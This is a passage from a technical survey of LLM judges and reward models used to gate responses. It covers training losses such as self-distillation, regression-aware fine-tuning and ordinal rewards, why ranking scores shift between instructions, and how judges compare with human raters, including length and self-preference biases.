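Ye and Ng treat the teacher's probabilities as fixed when they calculate the penalty's effect on the weights, to avoid pulling the teacher towards the less informed student. The teacher and student still share those weights, so every update changes both.

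Suppose the label is 5. The teacher gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to the scores 4, 5 and 6, and the student gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The three terms are then 0.22, 1.83 and 0.11, for a total of 2.17, so most of the loss still comes from the label. The penalty adds information because the label only identifies 5 as correct, whereas the teacher's probabilities also show that 4 and 6 are plausible and 1 is not. This may make up for some of what cross-entropy loses by ignoring the order of the scores.

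With plain cross-entropy, the judges' scores had an average correlation of 54.56 with GPT-4's ratings on the 850 test items. Self-distillation raised this to 58.65. All five judges improved, by 1.7 to 6.6 points. The two Llama-2-chat models, which had the most accurate labels, gained least. This would make sense if the teacher helps by smoothing out errors in the labels, but five judges are too few to be sure.

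The plain version omits both the teacher's term and the penalty, so the experiment does not isolate the penalty's effect. Some of the gain could come just from training the same network on examples with references. Combining two sources of labels made a bigger difference than self-distillation. Without self-distillation, judges trained on both similarity scores and self-ratings reached 54.56, compared with 47.40 for similarity scores alone and 45.29 for self-ratings alone.

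### How a judge can beat its own labels

The trained network can still score responses using a reference, as the teacher does. When Ye and Ng used it this way, its scores had a correlation of 70.34 with GPT-4's ratings, compared with 59.98 on the same test items for the method that produced its training labels.

This is possible because the judge cannot predict random errors in the labels. If similar responses have labels that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the judge learns to spread its probability over those labels, and the mean is close to the correct score. Part of the improvement may also come from using a mean as the judge's score, because a mean can fall between the whole numbers used in the self-ratings behind the labels. Averaging does not remove an error that all the labels share, such as a preference for responses that resemble GPT-4's.

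The relevant figure for a gate is still 58.65, the judge's result without a reference. Seeing the reference would add nearly 12 points, so self-distillation transfers only part of the benefit, but the judge without references is almost as accurate as the labelling method that had them.

### Training the mean directly

Self-J trains the probability of one digit but then uses the mean of all ten. Regression-aware fine-tuning removes this mismatch by applying squared error to the mean itself:

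L = (Σ c · p(c | x, y′) − z)².

In the earlier example with a label of 6, the judge that put 0.6 on 7 has a mean of 6.6 and a loss of 0.36. The judge that put 0.6 on 1 has a mean of 3 and a loss of 9.

Chiang and colleagues combined this loss with written critiques. They trained versions of Mistral-7B on about 100,000 responses that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 5, and averaged the correlations over four test sets:

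| Loss for the score | Critiques in training | Score used | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | Single digit | 0.488 |
| Cross-entropy | GPT-4's | Single digit | 0.557 |
| Cross-entropy | The judge's own | Single digit | 0.521 |
| Cross-entropy | The judge's own | Mean | 0.617 |
| Squared error | None | Mean | 0.623 |
| Squared error | The judge's own | Mean | 0.650 |

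With the judge's own critiques, switching from a single digit to the mean added 0.096, and changing the loss added another 0.033. Most of the benefit came from using the mean, which Self-J already does. A developer with an existing score-token judge could get that part of the benefit without retraining the judge.

The source of the critiques also matters. When Chiang and colleagues used squared error with GPT-4's critiques, the correlation was only 0.556. That judge was trained to score after GPT-4's critiques, but in use it scored after its own. On the training data, its typical error was 0.12 points after one of GPT-4's critiques and 0.63 after one of its own. Chiang and colleagues therefore had this judge write new critiques, paired them with the original scores, and trained a fresh copy of Mistral-7B on these pairs. The new judge's typical error was 0.45 with either the training critiques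 or its own.

### Reasoning judges

TRACT trains the judge to imitate every critique in its training data, whether or not the critique leads to an accurate score. Reinforcement learning can instead have the judge write several critiques of the same response and make those with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 if the final score matches the label and 0 if not, so when the label is 5, scores of 4 and 1 both get a reward of 0.

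Zhang and colleagues reward the judge for getting the mean close to the label:

reward = −(ẑ − z)² + λ log p(z),

where ẑ is now the mean of the digit probabilities and λ sets the weight of the second term. This trains the judge in two ways at once. It favours critiques that earn more than the others, and it also moves the digit probabilities directly towards the label.

Zhang and colleagues started from a Mistral-7B judge trained with TRACT, which had an average correlation of 0.632 in their own run. Reinforcement learning with the usual reward raised this to 0.641, and their reward raised it to 0.679. Squared error based on the most likely digit gave 0.634. They explain that most critiques from a well-trained judge already lead to the right digit, so these critiques all get the same reward, whether that digit has a probability of 0.8 or 0.9. The mean differs between these cases.

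A larger model, Qwen3-32B, improved from 0.626 after regression-aware fine-tuning to 0.710 after reinforcement learning. It gained an average of 0.093 on the three test sets unlike its training data and 0.057 on the one that resembled it. On that last set, the Mistral judge fell from 0.939 to 0.932. The larger gains on unfamiliar material are encouraging for a gate, which will receive unfamiliar instructions.

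Judges may not need critiques. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, scoring without a critique was more accurate in 30 of the 40 cases that used the mean. A critique tends to concentrate the judge's probabilities on one score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities on RewardBench was 0.103 without a critique and 0.039 with one, so with a critique the mean adds little information beyond the most likely digit. Critiques did improve the judges in TRACT, which suggests that training helps, but the gain was only from 0.623 to 0.650 when the loss and the mean were already in use.

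*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also reports results for two 27-billion-parameter judges from DeepSeek. The one that writes critiques averaged 69.9% on four benchmarks, and the one with a linear layer trained on pairs averaged 68.6%. The critique-writing judge was 11 points better on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness but 7 points worse on one that tests whether answers are correct. It outputs whole-number scores, and the correctness benchmark has 32 responses per prompt, so ties may explain some of the deficit.

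### Learning a distribution from pairs

The methods that train digit probabilities need a score for every response, while most large datasets contain only preferences. The ordinal probabilistic reward model in the same 2026 paper learns probabilities for the scores 1 to 9 from pairs. It calculates the chance that a score drawn for the preferred response is higher than a score drawn for the other one:

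P(1 beats 2) = Σ p₁(s) · P₂(score < s), for s from 1 to 9.

The loss is −log of the probability that the preferred response gets the higher score. Suppose the judge assigns probability 0.5 each to scores of 6 and 8 for the preferred response, and 0.5 each to 5 and 7 for the other. A score of 8 is always higher and a score of 6 is higher half the time, so the probability is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29.

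The team trained judges of several sizes on 130,000 pairs. Replacing this loss with the Bradley-Terry loss in the 32-billion-parameter judge reduced accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points, depending on the benchmark. Using the most likely score instead of the mean reduced accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mostly because of ties.

This loss always rewards the judge for moving the preferred response's score towards 9 and the other's towards 1, even if both responses are good or both are bad, so it does not make the 1 to 9 scale absolute. The team therefore labelled each response good, normal or bad, and trained the judge to put its probability on 7 to 9 for good responses, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones. GPT-4o supplied most of these labels, and people corrected them for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

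The extra labels hardly changed how well the 32-billion-parameter judge ranked responses, with average accuracy on the four benchmarks going from 74.2% to 73.9%. But its expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence in a label and how often it was right, fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. GPT-4o also helped produce the labels for that test, so some of the improvement may be agreement with GPT-4o.

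The team also trained ordinary classifiers on the same data, with good, normal and bad as the only classes. Choosing the most likely class gave an average accuracy of 54.3%, and using a weighted mean of the classes gave 70.6%. The weighted mean is close to Self-J's approach, and its accuracy was within about 3 points of the full method's.

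## Why a ranking score does not show that a response is good enough

A gate usually applies one threshold to every instruction. That only works if a score of 3 means the same for a poem as for a piece of code, and training on pairs of responses to the same instruction doesn't ensure this.

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to instruction x. If annotators prefer y₁ to y₂, the Bradley-Terry loss is

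L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Now add a number c(x) to the score of every response to x. The number can be different for each instruction. The difference inside the loss becomes

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Adding the same number to the scores of all responses to an instruction does not change the loss, because the number cancels. It also does not change the ranking of those responses, the winner in best-of-N sampling or the accuracy on any benchmark that compares responses to the same instruction. A judge could add 100 to every score for code and subtract 100 from every score for poems without affecting any of these. But a gate that shows only responses scoring above a threshold would then show all the code and none of the poems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, therefore warns against reading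 the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

Here are two judges that scored the same four responses. As before, a true quality of 6 or more is good enough to show.

| Instruction | True quality | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a birthday message | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Write a birthday message | 7 | −1 | 5 |
| Draft a lease | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Draft a lease | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both judges rank each pair correctly with a lead of 2 points, so both have a loss of 0.13 per pair. With Judge 2, a threshold of 4.5 separates the good responses from the poor ones. With Judge 1, a threshold of 1.5 lets through both poor leases and withholds both good birthday messages. No other threshold separates good from poor for Judge 1, because any threshold low enough to let through a birthday message also lets through both leases.

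### How far scores shift in practice

Real reward models shift their scores between instructions. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) examined six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the validation set of HelpSteer2. Differences between instructions, rather than between responses to the same instruction, accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in each model's scores. For human helpfulness ratings of the same responses, the figure was about zero. The Bradley-Terry loss can't be the only cause, because three of the six models were trained on ratings, and their figures ranged from 34% to 57%.

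This makes thresholds hard to reuse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also used HelpSteer, the 2023 predecessor of HelpSteer2. A threshold that kept the top 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% of the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same threshold kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Some of that increase could be justified, since the two datasets' responses come from different sources and may differ in quality. But an operator who expected to show 30% of responses could show twice as many.

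However, the shifts evidently reflect some of the variation in HelpSteer's human ratings between instructions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated each model's average score for an instruction from 12 separate responses, then subtracted it from the scores. This removes the shift and leaves the ranking within each instruction unchanged. Removing the shifts should have helped if they were arbitrary, but the average human rating of the top 30% of HelpSteer responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The original scores had selected responses with an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

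But they miss much of it. If a system kept each model's ranking of the responses to each instruction but chose perfectly how many to accept for each instruction, the average rating of the accepted responses would rise by another 0.36 to 0.48 points. Perfecting the rankings as well would add only about 0.04 to 0.06 points. Both figures are upper limits, because the perfect choice relies on the same imperfect ratings that measure its success. Still, they suggest that a gate has far more to gain from better comparisons across instructions than from better rankings within them, which are all that the usual benchmarks measure.

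Scores can also vary widely among equally good answers to one instruction. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019. The reward model Skywork gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8. A threshold of zero would withhold both correct answers. Viswanathan and colleagues give each instruction its own scale, shift and threshold in their analysis, but any threshold low enough to accept Farah would also accept Sock.

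### What makes scores more comparable

In the algebra, c(x) can take any value for each instruction. In practice, one network with shared weights produces all the scores, so what it learns from one instruction affects its scores for others. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, tested whether the average score for an instruction can be predicted from the instruction alone. For each of 4,000 instructions, they sampled 32 responses from each of five answering models, then fitted a linear model whose only input was an embedding of the instruction. On new instructions, it explained 46% to 59% of the variation in one reward model's average scores, depending on the answering model, whereas arbitrary shifts would have been impossible to predict.

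Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that training on many instructions, with only a few responses to each, may push a network towards a single scale. A predictable average can also be wrong, as it would be if a judge always added 5 points to its scores for code.

Annotators could also compare responses to different instructions. If they compare y₁, a response to x₁, with y₂, a response to x₂, the difference inside the loss contains c(x₁) − c(x₂), which does not cancel. If enough of these comparisons link all the instructions, the scores are fixed except for one constant added to all of them. An operator can allow for that constant when setting the threshold.

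Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, find no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same instruction. They argue that comparing responses to different instructions should produce more accurate labels, because the responses will differ more in quality on average. In their worked example, doubling the spread of quality raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%. But they assume that annotators' accuracy depends only on the difference in quality, which seems doubtful if annotators have to decide whether a poem is better than a bug fix.

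Training on ratings is more practical. For a group of responses to one instruction, the average squared error splits into two parts:

average squared error = error within the group + (average score − average rating)².

The second part penalises any shift away from the human ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested it by training otherwise identical models with and without it. Without it, a model with 1.7 billion parameters ranked slightly more pairs correctly (76.1% compared with 75.3%), but the top 30% of responses by its scores had an average rating 0.12 points lower, so it would have been worse in a gate. Training with the second part but shuffling the average ratings between instructions also gave worse selections, so the benefit came from having the right average for each instruction. In a separate experiment on preference pairs with ratings, the model trained on ratings beat one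 trained with the Bradley-Terry loss by 0.18 points. All the models were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

*WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on ratings drawn from users' reactions in real conversations, from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The 30% of HelpSteer responses it scored highest had an average HelpSteer rating of 3.24. This is within the range of the six models above, so training on user reactions gave it no clear advantage there.

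Another option is to calibrate the scores after training. A developer collects responses that people have marked as acceptable or not, and fits a curve that turns each score into a probability of being acceptable. This gives the scores a meaning for instructions and responses similar to those collected. But if the curve always rises with the score, it keeps the responses in the same order, so Judge 1 would still rank the poor leases above the good birthday messages.

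Correcting the order requires information about the instruction as well as the score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried several calibrations that used both, including one based on the model's average score for the instruction. None clearly improved on the original scores, and the best gained only 0.024 points, which could be chance.

### Selecting with Self-J

Self-J trains its judges on one scored response per instruction, so training never compares responses to the same instruction. The judges can still select among such responses, but the results show that the best judge for selecting a response may not be the best for deciding whether to answer.

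Ye and Ng tested selection on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions that measures how often a model's responses win against GPT-4 Turbo's. WizardLM-13b generated the responses, and the judges had been trained for another model, Vicuna-13b.

| Method | Wins on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| One response, no judge | 12.03% |
| Best of 32, judge trained on similarity alone | 14.47% |
| Best of 32, Self-J | 15.90% |
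| Best of 32, judge trained on self-ratings alone | 17.18% |

The judge trained on self-ratings alone was the best at selecting among responses to the same instruction, but its scores tracked quality across instructions less well. They had a correlation of 45 with GPT-4's ratings of Vicuna's responses, compared with 57 for Self-J. Ye and Ng explain that best-of-N sampling never compares scores between instructions, so self-ratings may be good enough for it. The similarity scores seem to help with a gate, which has to make that comparison.

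The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. The two judges differ in their labels and in their training, because only Self-J used self-distillation. Ye and Ng don't report best-of-32 results for Self-J without self-distillation, so either difference could be responsible. The gap of 1.28 points also amounts to only about ten of the 805 instructions, so it could be due to chance.

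A larger experiment shows more clearly that a judge can score responses well across different prompts but still be bad at comparing responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response with the highest score for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice.

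Landesberg found that 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, which does not help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs were tied. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, comparing the responses directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%.

A gate can use differences between prompts, which best-of-N ignores because it only compares responses to the same prompt. If a judge's scores reflected only which prompts the answering model handles badly, they would be useless for choosing among 32 responses to one prompt, but a gate could still use them to stop many poor responses.

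### Letting annotators reject every response

In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) propose letting annotators who see one or more responses either choose the best or reject them all. They call the choice to reject them all the outside option. Nvidia discarded such rejections from its preference data, but Rho and Lee train on them.

The method adapts a model of consumer choice by the economist Daniel McFadden. Each response has a value to the annotator, v(x, y), and rejecting them all has a value, C(x). Each option also has its own random noise, and the annotator picks the one with the highest total. C(x) is the standard that a response has to meet, and it can vary between instructions. For example, people may demand more of a factual answer than of a story.

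If the noise for each option is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice in such models, the probability of choosing response i from J responses is

P(i) = exp(v(x, yᵢ)) / [exp(C(x)) + Σⱼ exp(v(x, yⱼ))].

Now divide the top and bottom by exp(C(x)), and define the score as R(x, y) = v(x, y) − C(x). This gives rejection a score of zero:

P(i) = exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)), and P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)).

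Dividing the first probability by the second leaves exp(Rᵢ), so

Rᵢ = log[P(i) / P(reject all)].

The score is therefore the log-odds of choosing the response over rejecting everything. When only one response is offered, annotators are equally likely to accept or reject it if its score is zero, and more likely to accept it if its score is positive. An operator who wants more certainty can set a threshold above zero, such as log 9 (about 2.2) for a 90% probability of acceptance.

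Suppose two responses have scores of 1 and −1. The model predicts that annotators choose the first 67% of the time, choose the second 9% of the time and reject both 24% of the time. Adding 5 to both scores would leave the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, but in this model it reduces the predicted chance that annotators reject both to 0.2%. The training loss is −log of the predicted probability of what the annotator did, so if the annotator rejected both responses, the shift raises the loss from 1.4 to 6.1. The model also keeps the ranking information, because among annotators who choose one of the two responses, the probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley-Terry model.

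### Why the data should not be rebalanced

If annotators reject most of what they see, a developer may want to even out the training data by dropping some of the rejections. This moves the zero point. Let Q be the real share of each outcome and H its share after rebalancing. Rho and Lee show that the learned score becomes

R′ = R + log(H(i)/Q(i)) − log(H(reject)/Q(reject)).

For example, suppose annotators see two responses at a time, choose each of them 20% of the time and reject both 60% of the time. The developer rebalances the data so that each outcome makes up a third. Every score then rises by

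log(0.333/0.2) − log(0.333/0.6) = log 3 ≈ 1.1.

A response that annotators would accept only 25% of the time should score −1.1, but it now scores zero, so a gate at zero would start to accept such responses. In the extreme case, where all the rejections are removed, H(reject) is zero and the formula gives an infinite shift. The data then contain nothing that determines the zero point.

Rho and Lee advise developers not to rebalance at all. A high rejection rate shows that the answering model often fails, so they recommend improving that model instead. The formula suggests that developers who have already rebalanced their data and know the original shares could subtract the shift from the scores.

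### What the outside option assumes

Because the model assumes independent noise, the odds of choosing a response rather than rejecting them all don't depend on the other responses on offer. Real annotators may not behave like this. Suppose people would accept a response half the time, so its score should be zero. An annotator who sees two nearly identical copies of it will probably still reject both half the time and choose each copy 25% of the time. The score learned from these choices is log(0.25/0.5), or about −0.7, so a gate at zero would withhold the response. Rho and Lee call the assumption a tolerable approximation and accept that similar responses would need a more complex model. Two responses from the same answering model are often similar, so the problem could be common.

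The zero point also depends on the annotators. Lenient annotators reject fewer responses, which raises every score. If annotators' standards differ, zero reflects a mixture of those standards and may not match what a particular user would accept.

Rho and Lee tested the method only on simulated choices. A very small language model (270 million parameters) continued movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1. Positive continuations counted as acceptable. To simulate an annotator's choice, the program added Gumbel noise to the scores of two continuations and to a score of zero for rejection, then picked the option with the highest result. The simulated annotators therefore followed the method's assumptions exactly. They also applied the same standard to every prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether the method can learn standards that vary between instructions.

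Even under these conditions, a threshold of zero was too low for best-of-N sampling. As the number of responses per prompt rose from 1 to 32, the average quality of the selected responses improved, but false acceptances rose from 104 to 210. With 32 responses, 54% of the unacceptable responses selected scored above zero. A larger sample gives the judge more chances to overrate a poor response. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold as the number of responses grows, in a loop that stops sampling once a response passes.

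## How accurate the scores are

Ye and Ng had Self-J score responses to 850 instructions without reference answers, then measured how closely its scores followed GPT-4's ratings. They trained a separate judge for each answering model and compared these judges with UltraRM and Auto-J, two existing judges of the same size. The table shows Pearson correlations multiplied by 100.

| Answering model | Self-J | UltraRM | Auto-J |
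|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Ng's own 13b model | 56.94 | 43.50 | 37.02 |
| Vicuna-13b | 56.67 | 44.18 | 39.68 |
| WizardLM-13b | 53.10 | 50.68 | 37.88 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 64.87 | 63.83 | 53.71 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 61.65 | 62.69 | 49.43 |
| Average | 58.65 | 52.98 | 43.54 |

Self-J leads UltraRM by 5.7 points on average, but more than 90% of that lead comes from the first two answering models. The judges' correlations are close on the other three, and UltraRM's is higher on Llama-2-70b-chat. With 850 items, each correlation has a standard error of about 2 points, so the small differences could be due to chance. Even an average correlation of 58.65 means the judge's scores account for only about 34% of the variation in GPT-4's ratings.

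Training clearly helped, though. GPT-3.5-turbo, which had no special training as a judge, reached only 20.62 without a reference answer. Comparing several sampled responses, which needs no judge, reached 41.12.

### New instructions and new answering models

The 850 test instructions came from the same collection as the 30,000 that Self-J trained on. Ye and Ng added the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval as a harder test.

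| Judge | 850 items | All 1,655 items |
|---|---|---|
| Self-J | 58.65 | 55.02 |
| UltraRM | 52.98 | 53.29 |
| Auto-J | 43.54 | 44.96 |
| Trained on similarity alone | 47.40 | 41.76 |
| Trained on self-ratings alone | 45.29 | 44.81 |

Self-J's lead over UltraRM shrinks to 1.7 points, and Self-J may well have scored lower than UltraRM on AlpacaEval alone. Treating the pooled correlation as an average of the correlations on the two sets, which is not exact, would give Self-J about 51 on AlpacaEval and UltraRM about 54. The similarity scores seem to be the weak part, since the judge trained on them alone fell by 5.6 points and the one trained on self-ratings fell by only 0.5.

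Ye and Ng also had each judge score responses from answering models whose responses it had not been trained on. The judges generally still did better than the sampling method, and the one trained for Vicuna-13b did best across the five models. A developer who switches to a new answering model may therefore be able to keep the old judge, but may still have to change the threshold, because Self-J's labels rank each response against others from the same model.

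### Ranking 95 chat models

AlpacaEval also has a leaderboard, where GPT-4 compares each chat model's responses with those of an older model, text-davinci-003. Ye and Ng ranked 95 of these chat models by the average score a judge gave their responses. The five Self-J judges had an average Kendall's tau of 0.64 with GPT-4's ranking, which means they ordered about 82% of model pairs the same way. The judge trained for Vicuna-13b had the highest tau, 0.69, and the one trained for Ye and Ng's own model had the lowest, 0.51.

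Even the best judge made some very large errors:

| Chat model | Rank by GPT-4 | Rank by the Vicuna judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 9 | 46 |
| Claude 2 | 18 | 54 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 | 24 | 57 |
| Claude 2.1 | 35 | 72 |
| Recycled WizardLM-7b v2.0 | 43 | 8 |
| Recycled WizardLM-7b v1.0 | 58 | 20 |

The judge underrated several commercial models and overrated some small open ones. GPT-4 may have scored related models too highly, but that would not explain Claude's ranking. The judge may also have rewarded length or a particular style, but the rankings alone cannot show whether it did. The average scores are so close that a slight bias can move a model dozens of places. GPT-4-0613 scored 4.86 on the scale from 0 to 9, only 0.57 below first place.

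The decision whether to answer depends on the score of a single response, and judges are less accurate on single responses than on averages. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and judge models rated 300 responses for traits such as deference and guardedness. The correlation between human and judge ratings of single responses ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait. For guardedness, averaging the ratings for each of the 25 models raised the correlation from 0.60 to 0.78.

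### From GPT-4 to people

All of Self-J's results measure agreement with GPT-4, and agreement with people could be very different. If GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.6 with people's, a judge with a correlation of 0.587 with GPT-4 could have a correlation with people of anything from −0.30 to almost 1. If the judge's errors were unrelated to GPT-4's, its correlation with people would be 0.587 × 0.6, or about 0.35.

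More recent work tests judges against people directly, usually by asking whether a judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. It is easy to get this comparison wrong. An average of several people's ratings is less noisy than one person's, so a judge compared with the average has an easier target than a person compared with a colleague. If a judge has correlation r_J with a typical person, two people have correlation r_P with each other, and everyone's ratings have the same spread, then the judge's correlation with the average of k people is

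r_J × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) r_P)).

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the effect. The correlation between two people's scores was 0.474, and between a judge's and a person's it was 0.418. Against the average of three people's scores, the judge's correlation rises to 0.418 × √(3/(1 + 2 × 0.474)), or 0.519. This is above 0.474, so the judge appears to beat humans when it does not.

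*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) makes this kind of comparison between a judge's correlation with the average of 16 experts and the average correlation between two experts, which was 0.158. It concludes that the judge is closer to the consensus than the experts are to each other. By the formula, a typical expert's correlation with the average of the other 15 would also be higher than 0.158, at about 0.34.

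### How closely judges match people

Mukherjee and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing individual raters with each other. Three people and five judge models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages.

| What they scored | Two people | A judge and a person | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.530 |
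| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.356 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.349 |

Task quality means whether the answer meets requirements that a rater can check. On this measure, the judges reached 88% of the level of agreement between people, and the best judge did slightly better than a typical person. On the other two measures, the judges reached only 58% and 66%. The result for hallucinations, or invented facts, is a problem for a gate because such errors are among the main failures it is supposed to stop.

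On those two, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, so they seem to share a standard that people don't. Averaging several judges' scores then brings the result closer to that standard, not the human one. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found a similar consensus among judges. On 300 items, three judges agreed with each other more than three people did (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.82 for the judges and 0.69 for the people). An operator who checks a gate with a second judge model may therefore learn very little.

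Training improved accuracy only slightly when Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on human labels, using a separate set of health questions. The average correlation with people's scores rose from 0.08 to 0.13, while the models' scores went from varying about a third as much as people's to varying slightly more. If used to decide whether to answer, the trained judges would look more decisive without being much more accurate.

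Judges do much better on narrow questions with clear criteria. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a judge decided whether responses broke a particular rule. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time (a kappa of 0.71), and pairs of people agreed 88.9% of the time (0.76). In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges agreed with the combined labels of five experts, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts.

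### When people disagree

People disagree about the quality of some responses, so a judge has no agreed score to match. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed three sets of human ratings from software engineering. In one set, six people rated 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to code changes, on a scale from 0 to 4. For nearly half of the messages, the ratings differed by at least 2 points. If a gate's threshold is 2, and one rater gives a message 1 while another gives it 3, neither passing nor blocking the message is clearly an error.

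Earlier work had found that judges seemed to outperform people on such contested items. When he and colleagues compared the judge with a person whose ratings they had removed from the panel, the judge's apparent advantage in rating how well a message explains a change shrank. Selection may explain some of the remaining advantage. Items count as contested because the panel's members disagreed on them, so the panel's agreement on these items is bound to be low. The judge's scores weren't used to choose the items, so selection doesn't lower its agreement in the same way. When the team put a person in the judge's place on a set of code summaries, that person showed a similar apparent advantage. Over all items, the best judge on each of the three benchmarks scored below the human baseline.

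A judge's accuracy also depends on whose ratings its scores are compared with. SummEval is a set of 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers rated separately. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters score the same summaries, using the mean of the digit probabilities as Self-J does. The largest model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

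One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But they rated something different from what the experts rated, because the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge did. Making the judge 64 times larger raised its correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers stayed near zero.

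Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right, but a developer who tuned a gate on one group's ratings could find it useless when tested against the other's. The judge's correlation was also well below that of a typical expert, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with those of the other two experts. That figure may be inflated, since the experts revised their ratings after seeing each other's. On relevance, one of the four qualities they rated, the judge and the typical expert both had a correlation of about 0.59.

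### Length and formatting

Judges can reward features that have little to do with quality, and length is the best known. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures the bias in pairs of responses where the better one is known:

length bias = accuracy when the better response is longer − accuracy when it is shorter.

A judge that favors longer responses is more accurate on a benchmark where the better response is usually the longer one. Suppose a judge picks the better response 85% of the time when that response is longer and 55% of the time when it is shorter, a length bias of 30 percentage points. Its overall accuracy is 76% on a benchmark where the better response is longer in 70% of pairs, but 70% on a benchmark where the better response is longer in half of them.

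The same work found a strong effect of this kind for judges that assess answers about images. These judges tended to prefer the more informative answer even when it was wrong. Their accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was the wrong one in 32% of pairs. When the team raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance.

Length does not always affect scores much, however. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between an answer's length and its score was at most 0.15. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specialist models but did not score higher for their length. Narayanan found that the judge's scores for summaries did depend on length, but length explained little of the difference between the systems that wrote them. Which system wrote a summary accounted for 39.5% of the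 variation in the judge's scores, and for 36.9% after correcting for length.

A developer could apply a similar correction in a gate by estimating how much the score rises with length and subtracting that amount. But longer answers are sometimes better, and then the correction removes real information. Human ratings of both short and long responses would show how much of the effect to remove.

Other corrections have had modest results. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested ways to reduce biases towards length, markdown formatting and text from particular models. The improvements for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o were not statistically significant, but with a sample of 400, the test could only detect effects of about 4 to 5 percentage points or more, so smaller benefits are possible. The bias towards formatting also varied by subject, so it is hard to correct with one adjustment for all instructions.

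### Preference for a model's own text

Several studies have found that language models favour their own responses when they act as judges. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of this preference is ordinary error. The studies count how often a judge picks its own response when that response is wrong or worse than the alternative. But the judge could not answer those questions well itself, so it may be unable to tell which response is better.

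To separate the two explanations, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's response with an equally bad one from another model and asked the judge to choose again. If the judge picks its own bad response 40% of the time and another model's 35% of the time, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference. The results for one family of models on AlpacaEval were:

| Judge | Picks its own worse response | Self-preference after the control |
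|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

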